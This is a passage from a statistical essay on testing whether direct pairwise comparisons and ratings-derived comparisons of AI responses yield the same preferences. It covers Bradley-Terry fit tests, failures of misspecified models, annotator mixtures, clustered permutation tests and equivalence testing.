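The saving depends on the model being right. The statisticians Anuran Makur and Japneet Singh have worked out how much data it takes to check that. They define the separation distance as the distance between a single dataset's preference matrix and the nearest matrix that obeys the model.

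In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, Makur and Singh (2024) use a random walk to measure how far preferences are from the Bradley-Terry model. The walk starts at some item, picks an opponent at random, and moves there with the probability that the opponent would win. Under Bradley-Terry, the time it spends at each item in the long run is proportional to the item's strength, and it moves from $i$ to $j$ as often as from $j$ to $i$. For the earlier items with strengths 4, 2 and 1, the walk spends 4/7 of its time at A and 2/7 at B. B beats A with probability 1/3 and A beats B with probability 2/3, so the rates of movement from A to B and from B to A are proportional to $4/7\times1/3$ and $2/7\times2/3$, which are equal. If people's preferences were cyclic, the walk would circulate in one direction and the opposing rates would differ. Makur and Singh add up the squares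 of these differences and prove that, under mild conditions, the result is within a constant factor of the distance to the nearest Bradley-Terry matrix.

Their later test works for any score-based model with a known link function, including Thurstone. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, divide the labels on each pair into two halves. They fit the scores to the first half, which gives a predicted probability $\hat F_{ij}$ for each pair. If $i$ wins $Z$ of the $m$ labels in the second half, the pair contributes

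$$\frac{Z(Z-1)}{m(m-1)}+\hat F_{ij}^2-2\hat F_{ij}\frac{Z}{m}.$$

This corrects for noise in the same way as $T$, with the model's prediction in place of the second format. Its expected value is $(p_{ij}-\hat F_{ij})^2$. For example, if the model predicts 0.6 and $i$ wins three of four labels, the contribution is $0.5+0.36-0.9=-0.04$. As with $T$, a negative term means the gap, here between the observed share and the prediction, is smaller than chance would usually produce.

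To set the threshold, they draw many sets of scores at random, simulate labels from each, and take the 95th percentile of the statistic across the simulations. The threshold barely changed when they drew the scores in two clusters instead of spreading them evenly, which is reassuring because the analyst doesn't know the true scores. In their simulations, a version that used all the labels for both steps made fewer errors than the split version, but their proofs depend on the split.

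Both papers show that with $k$ labels on every pair, the smallest detectable separation distance is of order $1/\sqrt{kd}$, and no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The 2024 proof uses the hidden matching from Rastogi and colleagues, in which preferences are evenly split for every pair of items except a hidden set of matched pairs. No scores can reproduce these preferences, but the exceptions are as hard to find in one dataset as when comparing two formats.

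A misfit of this size can affect how items are ranked. Makur and Singh construct matrices at a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$ from Bradley-Terry in which the fitted scores rank one item above another, even though the second has the higher average chance of winning. With a fixed number of labels per pair, no test can detect a departure much smaller than this.

### Results on real data

The 2024 test rejected Bradley-Terry for one-day international cricket between the eight teams that had played each other most from 1999 to 2017. Makur and Singh attribute this partly to home advantage, which a single score per team can't express. For fifteen American football teams, the model fitted well over a few recent seasons but not over longer periods, probably because the teams' strengths changed.

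Makur and Singh's 2025 paper includes data closer to preference labels, from the LMSYS leaderboard, where people compare answers from two chatbots. They took the chatbots that appeared most often, used up to 200 labels per pair, and repeated the test with many random splits of the labels. For small groups of chatbots, about 10 percent of the splits gave a statistic above the threshold, for both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. For 21 chatbots, about 60 percent did. Makur and Singh suggest rating chatbots in groups of about nine.

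The rise from 10 to 60 percent could occur even if the models fit larger groups just as well, because the test is more sensitive with more chatbots and could detect the same degree of misfit more often. The analysis also kept track of which answer came first, so a preference for the first answer counts as a departure from the model, even if a single score describes each chatbot well. The items were chatbots, and each comparison between them combined a mixture of prompts, so the result may not carry over to individual responses to one prompt.

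Singh and Davidov (2026) develop tests for cyclical preferences in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*. The tests apply to comparisons with a numerical outcome, such as a winning margin, including data where most pairs were never compared. They report substantial intransitivity in real datasets where earlier analyses had not recognised it.

### The price of a fit check

The smallest detectable departure from the model shrinks at the same rate as the smallest format difference that the model-free test can detect. If most pairs are nearly even, the constants can be approximated from the variances of the statistics. The table uses this approximation to show how many labels per pair each format must supply for a test at the 5 percent level to have 90 percent power. The first two rows are for a root-mean-square difference of 0.1 between the formats, and the other two are for a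 departure of 0.1 from Bradley-Terry within one format.

| Test | $d=16$ | $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Format difference, assuming Bradley-Terry ($\Lambda$) | 10 | 0.5 |
| Format difference, model-free ($T$) | 22 | 3.3 |
| Fit of Bradley-Terry, if the best-fitting scores were known | 11 | 2.1 |
| Fit of Bradley-Terry, using half the labels to estimate the scores | 23 | 4.2 |

(Half a label per pair means one label on every second pair.)

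A correct model therefore cuts the number of labels by a factor of about 2 with 16 items and nearly 7 with 100. But an analyst who also wants to rule out a departure from the model as large as the format difference needs far more labels than $\Lambda$ requires. Even the optimistic figure in the third row is more than half the number of labels needed for the model-free test, and the split test needs slightly more than the model-free test. It makes little sense to collect extra labels to justify the model if they would be enough for the model-free test.

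Checking the model is more worthwhile if the labels already exist, or if one check can support many later comparisons of similar items. In the second case, the analyst has to argue that the new items resemble the old ones.

Makur and Singh's test can check model fit on reward-model data, even though no comparisons link the prompts. They note that it still works when the items form disconnected groups, because it needs only the predicted probabilities within each group. Only prompts with at least three responses are informative, since Bradley-Terry fits any single pair perfectly. The test also needs at least three labels per pair, so that two remain after the split.

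### Choosing the test after checking the fit

A natural procedure is to check the model's fit first, then use the Bradley-Terry test if the model fits and the model-free test if it doesn't. If all of these steps use the same labels, the final test no longer has its nominal Type I error rate.

Consider three responses with many labels on each pair, and suppose that the formats agree and the Bradley-Terry model is true. The analyst adds the goodness-of-fit statistics of the two formats and rejects the model if the sum exceeds 5.99, the 5 percent threshold on 2 degrees of freedom. If the model passes, the test based on $\Lambda$ still wrongly rejects equality 5 percent of the time, because in large samples $\Lambda$ is independent of the fit statistics. The model fails by chance 5 percent of the time, and the analyst then uses Pearson's model-free test. In these cases, Pearson's test wrongly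 rejects equality 29 percent of the time, because the chance irregularities that made the model fit poorly in one format also make the two formats look different. The overall Type I error is 6.2 percent instead of 5.

More seriously, a wrong model often passes the fit test. With 16 items and five labels per pair, a fit test with known scores would miss a departure of 0.1 about six times in ten. The analyst would then use the Bradley-Terry test in most cases where its assumptions fail.

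The simplest remedy is again to choose the test before seeing the labels. An analyst who wants to check the fit first can use separate labels, such as those from a pilot study, so that chance errors in the check don't affect the main test.

An analyst can also use a statistic that benefits from the model, such as $W$ or $\Lambda$, and find its threshold by reshuffling labels within pairs. This gives a valid threshold for any statistic, whether or not the preferences follow a model. For the earlier example with 100 labels per pair, $W$ is $25^2+0^2+25^2=1{,}250$, and its permutation p-value is about 0.008, compared with 0.02 for $T$. If Bradley-Terry is roughly right, the analyst gets most of the saving in labels. If it is badly wrong, the test loses power, but its Type I error stays at 5 percent. $W$ also works with one label per pair, because swapping the two formats' labels on a pair changes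 the win totals. However, a failure to reject is at most evidence that each item wins equally often in both formats, and individual pairs could still differ.

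## How a wrong model gives a wrong verdict

A Bradley-Terry test of $P=Q$ compares fitted scores. If the model is wrong, equal scores do not imply equal preferences, so the test can miss a real difference between the formats, however many labels there are. It can also reject $P=Q$ when the formats agree. Both errors can occur with only three items.

### A real difference that the test misses

Suppose people choose at random in direct comparisons, but in comparisons derived from ratings, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. Each format has 50 labels for every pair.

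| Pair | Direct | Ratings-derived | Bradley-Terry fit to either format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In the ratings-derived labels, A wins 80 percent of the time against B and 20 percent against C, which is half overall. The same is true of B and C. Since a Bradley-Terry fit depends only on each item's total wins, it gives all three items the same score in both formats, apart from chance. The likelihood-ratio test therefore has nothing to detect. $\Lambda$ exceeds its 5 percent threshold only about 2.6 percent of the time, and collecting more labels does not help. (The figure is below 5 percent because labels that split 80–20 are less noisy than the even labels that the fit assumes.)

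The model-free statistic compares each pair separately, so its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=3\times\frac{50\,(0.3)^2}{2}=6.75.$$

Reshuffling the labels gives a 5 percent threshold of about 1.1, which $T$ exceeds more than 99 percent of the time. The win-total statistic $W$ does no better than $\Lambda$, because every item has the same expected number of wins in both formats.

The same failure can happen without a cycle. For example, the probabilities for A over B, B over C and A over C could be 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 in direct comparisons, and 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 in comparisons derived from ratings. Both matrices are strongly transitive and rank the items A, B, C. With one label on each pair, the expected number of wins is 1.5 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C in either format, so Bradley-Terry fits the same probabilities to both: 0.68, 0.68 and 0.82. The two formats differ by 0.1 on every pair,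 and with 200 labels per pair $T$ would detect this about nine times in ten. A goodness-of-fit test with that many labels would also show that the model is wrong for the direct comparisons.

### A false difference from collecting different pairs

Now suppose both formats share the cyclic matrix, so $P=Q$, but cover different pairs. The direct comparisons include only A–B and B–C, and the ratings-derived ones only A–B and A–C. Each format still links all three items, so the analyst can fit the model and compute $\Lambda$.

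In the direct comparisons, A usually beats B and B usually beats C, so the fit ranks them A, B, C and predicts that A beats C 94 percent of the time. In the ratings-derived comparisons, C usually beats A and A usually beats B, so the fit ranks them C, A, B. With 50 labels per pair, $\Lambda$ is about 70, well above the threshold of 5.99, so the test is almost certain to reject $P=Q$ even though $P=Q$ is true.

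A transitive matrix can produce the same error. Suppose that, in both formats, A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.6, and A beats C with probability 0.9. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two probabilities imply that A beats C with probability 0.69.

| Shared matrix | Pair | True probability | Fit to A–B and B–C | Fit to A–B and A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | A over B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
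| | B over C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| | A over C | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Transitive | A over B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| | B over C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| | A over C | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Both fits to the transitive matrix rank the items correctly, but they place C at different distances behind B. The test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis more than half the time with 50 labels per pair, and nearly 90% of the time with 100.

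Checking the model's fit within each format would not reveal the error, because two pairs that link three items always fit Bradley-Terry exactly. The two degrees of freedom in $\Lambda$ explain the wrong verdict. One compares A–B between the formats, which is the comparison the analyst wants. The other checks whether the three pairs are consistent with a single set of scores, and it can fail either because the formats differ or because the model is wrong.

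$T$ keeps its Type I error at 5 percent because it uses only A–B, the one pair that both formats cover. A permutation threshold also controls the Type I error of $\Lambda$. Reshuffling can't move the B–C or A–C labels, so the reshuffled values of $\Lambda$ are as large as the observed value.

### What a wrong model estimates

Both failures follow from a general property of maximum likelihood. With many labels, the fitted scores are those that minimise

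$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\left[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{f_{ij}}+(1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-f_{ij}}\right],\qquad f_{ij}=\sigma(w_i-w_j),$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of labels on the pair. The bracket is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probability is from the true one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the equivalent result for reward models trained on prompts and responses.

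If Bradley-Terry holds, one set of scores makes every bracket zero, and the label counts affect only the precision of the estimates. If it doesn't, improving the fit on one pair worsens it on another, and the pairs with the most labels have the most influence. The best-fitting scores then depend on which pairs people labelled and how often.

This problem can occur even when both formats cover every pair. In the transitive matrix, for example, the three pairs might have equal numbers of direct comparisons, while dropping ties removes half of the ratings-derived labels on the two closer pairs. The fitted gap between neighbouring items is then 0.76 for the direct comparisons and 0.86 for the ratings-derived ones, although the decisive labels have the same distribution in both formats. This discrepancy is much smaller than when whole pairs are missing, and the test would need roughly 1,000 labels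 per pair to reject half the time.

The analyst can prevent false differences of this kind by using the same pairs in both formats and giving each pair the same share of the labels in both. Both fits then have the same target when $P=Q$. The chi-square threshold is still inexact if the model is wrong. For example, with the cyclic matrix and equal numbers of labels on all three pairs, the test rejects about 1 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

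Another option is to define the scores so that they don't depend on the label counts. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) takes the log-odds of every pair and finds the scores whose differences are closest to them, weighting all pairs equally. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the LMSYS leaderboard paper, also describes a version of the scores that remains meaningful when win rates are not transitive. These definitions give both formats the same scores to estimate, but the cyclic matrix and coin tosses still get identical scores.

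Pukdee and colleagues trained small neural networks on synthetic labels from two sets of preferences, one that obeyed Bradley-Terry and one that did not. Both sets had the same best Bradley-Terry approximation. With 131,072 labels, the networks' scores were close to the scores of that approximation, with root-mean-square errors of 0.10 and 0.07. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that obeyed the model and 6.6 points for those that did not. A test that compared only the learned scores would have missed the difference between the two sets.

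### Departures in real preference data

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested Bradley-Terry on eight large datasets, mostly of games and sports, and rejected it for all of them. One was Chatbot Arena, with 129 language models and about 1.5 million votes. The reported p-value of 0.001 for that dataset comes from a second version of their test, after the standard version did not reject Bradley-Terry. Doubling the p-value to allow for two attempts still leaves fairly strong evidence, but with so many votes, a small departure from Bradley-Terry would be enough to produce it.

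Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a systematic departure from Bradley-Terry in 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between versions of the same language model were 1.37 times as decisive as it predicts. The figure was 1.26 for models of different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for models from the same lab. They attribute this to people judging near-copies on the few details that differ, as with the garbled copy in the earlier example. The effect was stronger when the two models' answers were more alike in wording and formatting.

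Near-copies are probably common in reward-model data, where one language model often writes all the responses to a prompt. Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley-Terry may fail when someone creates the preferred response by editing the rejected one. If the direct comparisons contain more near-copies than the comparisons derived from ratings, the fitted scores could differ between the two formats even if people's preferences are the same.

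### Mixtures of annotators

Bradley-Terry can fail for a group even if it holds for every member. Suppose half the annotators give A, B and C strengths of 16, 4 and 1, and the other half choose at random. The model holds for each half. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.65 for A over B, 0.65 for B over C and 0.72 for A over C. Given the first two probabilities, Bradley-Terry requires 0.78 for A over C. The mismatch arises because averaging probabilities is not the same as averaging scores.

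Differences in taste can also make the pooled preferences cyclic. For example, three equal groups of annotators might all use strengths of 16, 4 and 1, but the first group ranks the items A > B > C, the second B > C > A and the third C > A > B. In the pooled labels, A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.55.

In a snack-choice experiment discussed in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61 percent of the time. Bradley-Terry would predict 88 percent for the last pair from the other two. The paper shows that people with fixed and consistent tastes could produce these figures exactly if 39 percent of them liked fruit snacks best and nearly all the rest ranked them last. Its statistical analysis found that differences between people explained the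 data well, without assuming that any pair was especially hard to compare.

Showing that the model fits each annotator therefore doesn't justify using it for pooled labels. One alternative is to model the mixture, as *MiCRo* (2025) does by treating each label as coming from one of several subpopulations, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores.

When annotators have different preferences, even their average score can be impossible to recover from pooled labels. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove this in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* for two annotators and two responses, with unlimited labels. If one annotator picks response A 80 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, the pooled rate is 60 percent and the average score difference between the responses is 0.49. If the rates are 99.9 and 20.1 percent, the pooled rate is still 60 percent but the average difference is 2.76. Equal fitted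 scores in two formats therefore do not show that annotators felt equally strongly in both.

### Errors in the link function

A model can also have the wrong link function, even if each item has a single score. The logistic and normal curves are so close that choosing between them rarely matters. Suppose preferences follow the Thurstone model, with A preferred to B, and B to C, 70% of the time. If the two formats covered different pairs, as in the false difference above, a Bradley-Terry test would wrongly find a difference between the formats half the time only with about 19,000 labels per pair. With the transitive matrix of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, about 45 labels per pair would be enough.

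Careless annotators can cause larger link errors. When a fixed share of labels is random, no preference probability can get close to 0 or 1, however far apart the items are. The earlier mixture, in which half the annotators chose at random, is an extreme case. Its pooled preferences still follow a single score per item, but the link function is much flatter than the logistic.

An analyst can estimate the link function instead of assuming it. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) does this by alternating between fitting the scores and fitting a non-decreasing curve, of any shape, that turns score differences into probabilities. This improved predictions in experiments on synthetic and sports data. But with any such curve, a model with one score per item is strongly transitive, so it still cannot reproduce a cycle or the snack data.

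### Which ranking the fitted scores give

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, if every pair has the same number of labels, the fitted scores rank items by their Borda count even when the model fails. An item's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other items. The result holds even if the labels come from annotators with different tastes.

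The Borda ranking can contradict the preferences on a pair. In the snack data, M&M's beat fruit snacks 58 percent of the time, but their average win rate is 37 percent because they lose heavily to KitKat. Fruit snacks have an average win rate of 40.5 percent, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks them above M&M's.

The ranking also depends on which other items are included. Suppose we add two exact duplicates of M&M's, and people choose between identical packets at random. M&M's now average 43.5 percent and fruit snacks 41.3 percent, so their order reverses although nobody's preferences have changed. Procaccia and colleagues show that near-duplicates can have this effect on reward models. They had a language model write descriptions of Paris and act as annotators with different interests. The reward model scored descriptions about romance highest with the original data, but scored those about art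 highest after near-duplicates were added. Weighting responses by how different they were from the others largely removed the effect.

Unequal numbers of labels can cause reversals even when preferences are strongly transitive, as Tang and colleagues show. A small example has four items ranked A, B, C, D:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | C over D | B over D | A over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
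| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If people compare only A–C, C–D and B–D, the fit puts A slightly above C, C slightly above D, and B far above D. It therefore ranks B above A and predicts that B beats A 80 percent of the time, when A wins 55 percent of the time.

Makur and Singh show that Bradley-Terry and Borda rankings can disagree after a small departure from the Bradley-Terry model, but this result depends on how they compute the Bradley-Terry scores. They score each item by the share of time a random walk spends at it, not by maximum likelihood. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.85 and A beats C with probability 0.6. B has a higher Borda count than A (62.5 percent against 60 percent), so a maximum-likelihood fit with equal numbers of labels for each pair also ranks B first. The random walk spends 43 percent of its time at A and 41 percent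 at B, so it ranks A first. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, all three rankings agree.

In Makur and Singh's construction, the difference between the two items' average chances of winning shrinks in proportion to $1/d$ as the number of items grows, so the reversal affects close items. An analyst comparing rankings from two formats should still compute both the same way, because changing the method could by itself reverse close items.

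### The case for the parametric test

Supporters of the parametric test can reply that a reward model also gives each response a single score, so a difference that the scores can't express may not matter for training. For the standard loss we can make this precise. Let $z=r_i-r_j$ be the difference between the reward model's scores for two responses. The expected loss for one label on this pair is

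$$-p_{ij}\log\sigma(z)-(1-p_{ij})\log\sigma(-z)=\log(1+e^{z})-p_{ij}\,z.$$

The preference probability appears only in the last term. When we add up the loss over all labels, the sum of these last terms depends only on the total wins of each response. So if two datasets have the same pairs, the same number of labels on each pair and the same total wins, every reward model, including a large neural network, has the same loss on both. In the example of the missed difference, a reward model trained on either format would score A, B and C equally. "No difference" is therefore the right verdict if the analyst wants to know whether the formats would train different reward models.

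From this point of view, part of $T$'s power is used to detect differences that have no effect on training. $\Lambda$ and $W$ test only for differences in total wins, so they need fewer labels to detect them. Sun and colleagues defend the model's use in reward modelling on related grounds. They argue that a reward model needs to rank responses correctly, not predict exact probabilities, and that this is the aim of Bradley-Terry training.

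Results on prediction also suggest that a wrong model can be useful when labels are scarce. Tang and colleagues compared Elo, which updates a single score per player after every game, with a table of past win rates for every pair. On tennis matches, where most pairs of players rarely meet, Elo's average loss was 0.624. The table's was 0.682, barely better than the 0.693 from always predicting 50 percent. On Chatbot Arena the losses were nearly equal, at 0.661 for Elo and 0.662 for the table, although each language model was in about 23,000 comparisons. The table was slightly better for the card game Hearthstone, which had 27 types of deck and thousands of games for each. These results concern prediction, not testing, but they show that when a test rejects Bradley-Terry, the rejection does not by itself mean that the model is a poor approximation.

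The defence depends on the logistic loss. Under a squared error on rating differences, for example, training labels with the same total wins could still lead to different scores. The defence also does not apply if the developer wants the preference probabilities, perhaps to report how often people prefer one response to another.

The argument also doesn't justify the false difference. Reward models trained on the two sets of pairs would disagree, so the datasets are not interchangeable for training, as the test indicates. But the analyst would be wrong to attribute the difference to the formats. Replacing the ratings with direct comparisons of the same pairs would not remove it, whereas collecting the missing pairs would.

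Neither failure can occur when each prompt has only two responses. Each response's total wins then come from a single pair, so the totals can't mask a difference in that pair's preference probability, and the scores for one prompt can't conflict with the labels from another.

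## Annotators who give many labels, and other threats to a valid p-value

The test that shuffles single labels assumes that the labels are independent. But most annotators label many pairs, and as Cattelan points out, one person's judgements are probably related. Someone who likes long answers will tend to favour the longer response in every pair. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the preference probability for a pair as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a given response. Estimating that chance well requires many annotators, and extra labels from the same few people are a poor substitute.

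### How shuffling single labels goes wrong

Suppose there are 20 pairs, each with a long and a short response. Half of all people always prefer the long one and the other half the short one, whichever format they use. Every entry of $P$ and $Q$ is then 0.5, so the formats agree. Four people compare all 20 pairs directly, and four others rate all the responses.

By chance, three of the four people in the direct group like long responses, but only one of the four raters does. On every pair, the long response therefore wins 3–1 in the direct comparisons and loses 1–3 in the ratings-derived ones. This gives $T=20\times0.25=5$. Shuffling single labels within each pair gives a p-value of 0.02, because independent labels would rarely produce such a large difference on all 20 pairs, but here all 20 differences come from the same chance split of people into groups.

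The test makes this mistake whenever one group has at least two more people who like long responses than the other, which happens 29 percent of the time. Adding pairs does not help, because the same eight people would label them. The problem remains when habits are weaker. If each person chose the longer response either 70 or 30 percent of the time, a test with ten people per format and 100 pairs would wrongly reject the null hypothesis about 14 percent of the time.

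Other kinds of grouped data cause the same problem. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) reports simulations in which observations in the same group shared an error, and a standard regression test at the 5 percent level rejected a true null hypothesis 38 to 49 percent of the time. *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020) reports that shuffling whole groups brought the error rate back to about 5 percent.

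### Shuffling whole annotators

If each person used only one format, the test should shuffle people, keeping each person's labels together. In the example, there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight people for the direct group. In 34 of them, the groups differ by at least as much as in the data, so the p-value is 0.49.

This test assumes that annotators are independent and that, under the null hypothesis, an annotator's whole set of labels has the same distribution in both formats. This is a stronger condition than $P=Q$. For example, rating might make people's habits more consistent without changing the average preference on any pair. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) explains that permutation tests are exact when whole distributions are equal, but can fail when only a feature of them, such as the median, is equal. Using the same number of annotators in each format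 makes the test less sensitive to this problem. Another option is to divide the statistic by an estimate of its standard error before shuffling.

The two groups also need similar workloads. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) allows two blocks of data to be swapped only if they have the same size and the same internal correlations. An annotator who compared five pairs can't be swapped with a rater whose ten scores supply 45 comparisons, so it helps to use each rating in only one comparison. For a few clusters that differ in size or noise, *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) gives an adjusted test.

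With very few annotators, the test can't reject. Three people per format allow only 20 arrangements, and swapping the two groups leaves $T$ unchanged, so the p-value can't be below 0.10. With four people per format, the minimum is 0.029.

### Swapping formats within a person

If each person labelled the same pairs in both formats, we can instead toss a coin for each annotator to decide whether to exchange all of their direct labels with all of their ratings-derived ones. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) describes both this scheme and the shuffling of whole blocks. People's stable tastes then cancel out of the difference between formats, because someone who likes long responses likes them in both.

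The swap assumes that only the format distinguishes a person's two sets of labels. If everyone rates first and compares second, practice, fatigue or memory of the ratings can create a difference or hide one. Randomising the order for each person mostly solves this, although memory can still make the formats look more alike than they would in separate groups. The test needs at least six people to reach p < 0.05, because with five there are only 32 patterns of swaps and the smallest possible p-value is 0.063.

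The estimate of the size of the difference must also change, because the formula for $T$ treats the formats as independent. If the same people supply both, $T$ is too low on average. Instead, the analyst can take each person's direct label minus their ratings-derived label on a pair, multiply the differences of two different people, and average all such products. The expected value of this average is again $(p-q)^2$.

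Winkler, Webster and colleagues found that restricting the shuffles reduced power by a small but consistent amount when the data were independent. They also tested brain scans from families for links with height and weight. With free shuffling, a few links were significant, but none remained significant when the shuffles were restricted to fit the family structure.

A test based on Bradley-Terry or Thurstone can instead let each annotator's scores deviate from the shared scores. Cattelan reviews such models and warns that they are harder to fit.

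### How many labels the dependence costs

Suppose each annotator gives $m$ labels, and any two labels from the same person have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average label is then larger than for independent labels by the factor

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of labels by it gives the effective sample size.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an idea of realistic values for the correlation between one annotator's votes. Seven annotators chose between stories from reasoning and non-reasoning language models, with 20 pairs in each of three match-ups. One annotator preferred the reasoning model's story 80 percent of the time and another only 37 percent. The estimated differences between annotators imply a correlation of roughly 0.06 to 0.15 for overall preference, so the 140 votes in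 a match-up were equivalent to about 36 to 65 independent votes. Across 18 combinations of match-up and question, the number of significant preferences fell from ten to five when the analysis allowed for differences between annotators.

Extra labels from the same person have limited value. As *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes for repeated ratings by language models, the effective sample size cannot exceed $1/\rho$. With $\rho=0.1$, one annotator's labels are never worth more than ten independent ones, and by a formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), it takes 36 labels from that person to be worth eight independent ones. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) similarly concluded that only more annotators could make its results reliable. Its three-person panel rated emojis chosen by language models, and removing any one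 of the three could change which model came first.

The design effect is exact for averages but only a guide for $T$. Each product in $T$ combines labels from two different people, so the products for two pairs vary together only to the extent that both people carry their habits from one pair to the other. If the same people label the same $m$ pairs, with equal variances and correlations, the variance of $T$ grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho^2$.

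| Labels per annotator | Average, $\rho=0.1$ | $T$, $\rho=0.1$ | Average, $\rho=0.3$ | $T$, $\rho=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.04 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 15.7 | 5.4 |

Weak habits therefore distort $T$ only slightly, but strong ones can distort it a lot. $W$ and $\Lambda$ are more sensitive to these habits because they add up an item's wins over many pairs, and one annotator's liking for an item affects all of them.

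Rastogi and colleagues shuffled labels individually in their crowdsourcing experiments, although the label counts suggest that each worker gave between four and ten labels. By this calculation, their p-values are probably somewhat too small, but not by much unless workers had strong habits.

### Differences that the format did not cause

A valid rejection shows that two sets of labels have different distributions. It does not show that the format is the reason.

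The comparisons and the ratings may come from different kinds of people. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged every pair in the same format. Among the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. Some of these reversals are due to chance, but with only two people per group, the data can't show how many. A developer who collected comparisons from experts and ratings from crowdworkers could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the format.

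Annotators can receive different instructions under the same heading. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked two separate groups of five designers to judge AI-generated designs. "Typography" meant the quality of the lettering for one group and whether the requested text appeared correctly for the other. "Which response is better?" and "How helpful is this response?" are also different questions, which people may answer differently in any format.

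Position on the screen can also affect direct comparisons, but not ratings of responses shown one at a time. Suppose people choose the left-hand response 55 percent of the time when two are equally good. If everyone sees a pair in the same order, this shifts its preference probability by 0.05 in the direct comparisons only. In the story study, the order varied between pairs, but all seven annotators saw a given pair in the same order. Varying the order between pairs stops a position preference from favouring one model overall, but the preference can still affect individual pairs, so a test of $P=Q$ needs a new random order for each annotator.

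If a developer collects one format months after the other, the labels may differ because annotators have become used to better responses in between. When the same people give both ratings and comparisons, the order of the tasks also matters. For the language model *Command A* (2025), annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 and then stated a preference. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but people may try to keep their preference consistent with the scores they have just given, which would hide a difference between the formats.

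Filtering can create large differences by itself. *SpeechCritic* (2026), for example, excludes comparisons of synthetic speech in which no answer won a strict majority. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A to B in both formats. If a dataset replaces every three labels with their majority, A wins 78 percent of the time. If it keeps only unanimous sets of three, A wins 93 percent. Comparing either figure with unfiltered labels would suggest a strong format effect where there is none. The analyst should therefore use the original labels with annotator identities, which Jha also recommends keeping and which are needed to shuffle whole annotators.

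### Testing many tasks at once

Six independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 26 percent chance of at least one false rejection. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the level by the number of tests. Rastogi and colleagues tested six tasks separately and got these p-values:

| Photo age | Taglines | Search results | Piano notes | Spelling mistakes | City distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
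| 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.187 | 0.514 | 0.657 | 0.750 |

Only the photo task has a p-value below the corrected threshold of $0.05/6=0.0083$. This doesn't show that the formats agree on the other five tasks, because each test had only a few hundred labels.

A correction also requires enough possible shuffles. With 100 tasks the threshold is 0.0005, so each task needs at least 1,999 shuffles. With four annotators per format, no number of shuffles is enough, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.029. An analyst who only wants to know whether the formats differ anywhere can avoid the correction by adding up $T$ over all tasks and running one test.

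### Showing that the formats agree

A large p-value can mean that the test was too weak, as in the earlier example with 50 labels per format. In the story study, readers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o 60.0 percent of the time at one level of reasoning effort and 62.9 percent at a higher one. Even before allowing for differences between annotators, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more between two match-ups, so it provides little evidence about whether the extra reasoning helped. Jha makes a similar point about rankings. Experts and crowdworkers ranked six language models in the same order, but Jha estimates that differences of the same size would change a ranking of ten models 86 percent of the time.

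To support agreement, the analyst can run an equivalence test. The analyst first chooses a margin $\delta_0$, the smallest root-mean-square difference between the formats that would matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least $\delta_0$. The analyst estimates the mean squared difference as $2T/(kN)$, computes an upper 95 percent confidence limit for it, and concludes that the formats are equivalent if the limit is below $\delta_0^2$. Reshuffling can't supply this limit, because it simulates data in which the formats agree exactly. The analyst can instead approximate the standard error by recomputing the estimate with each annotator left out in turn.

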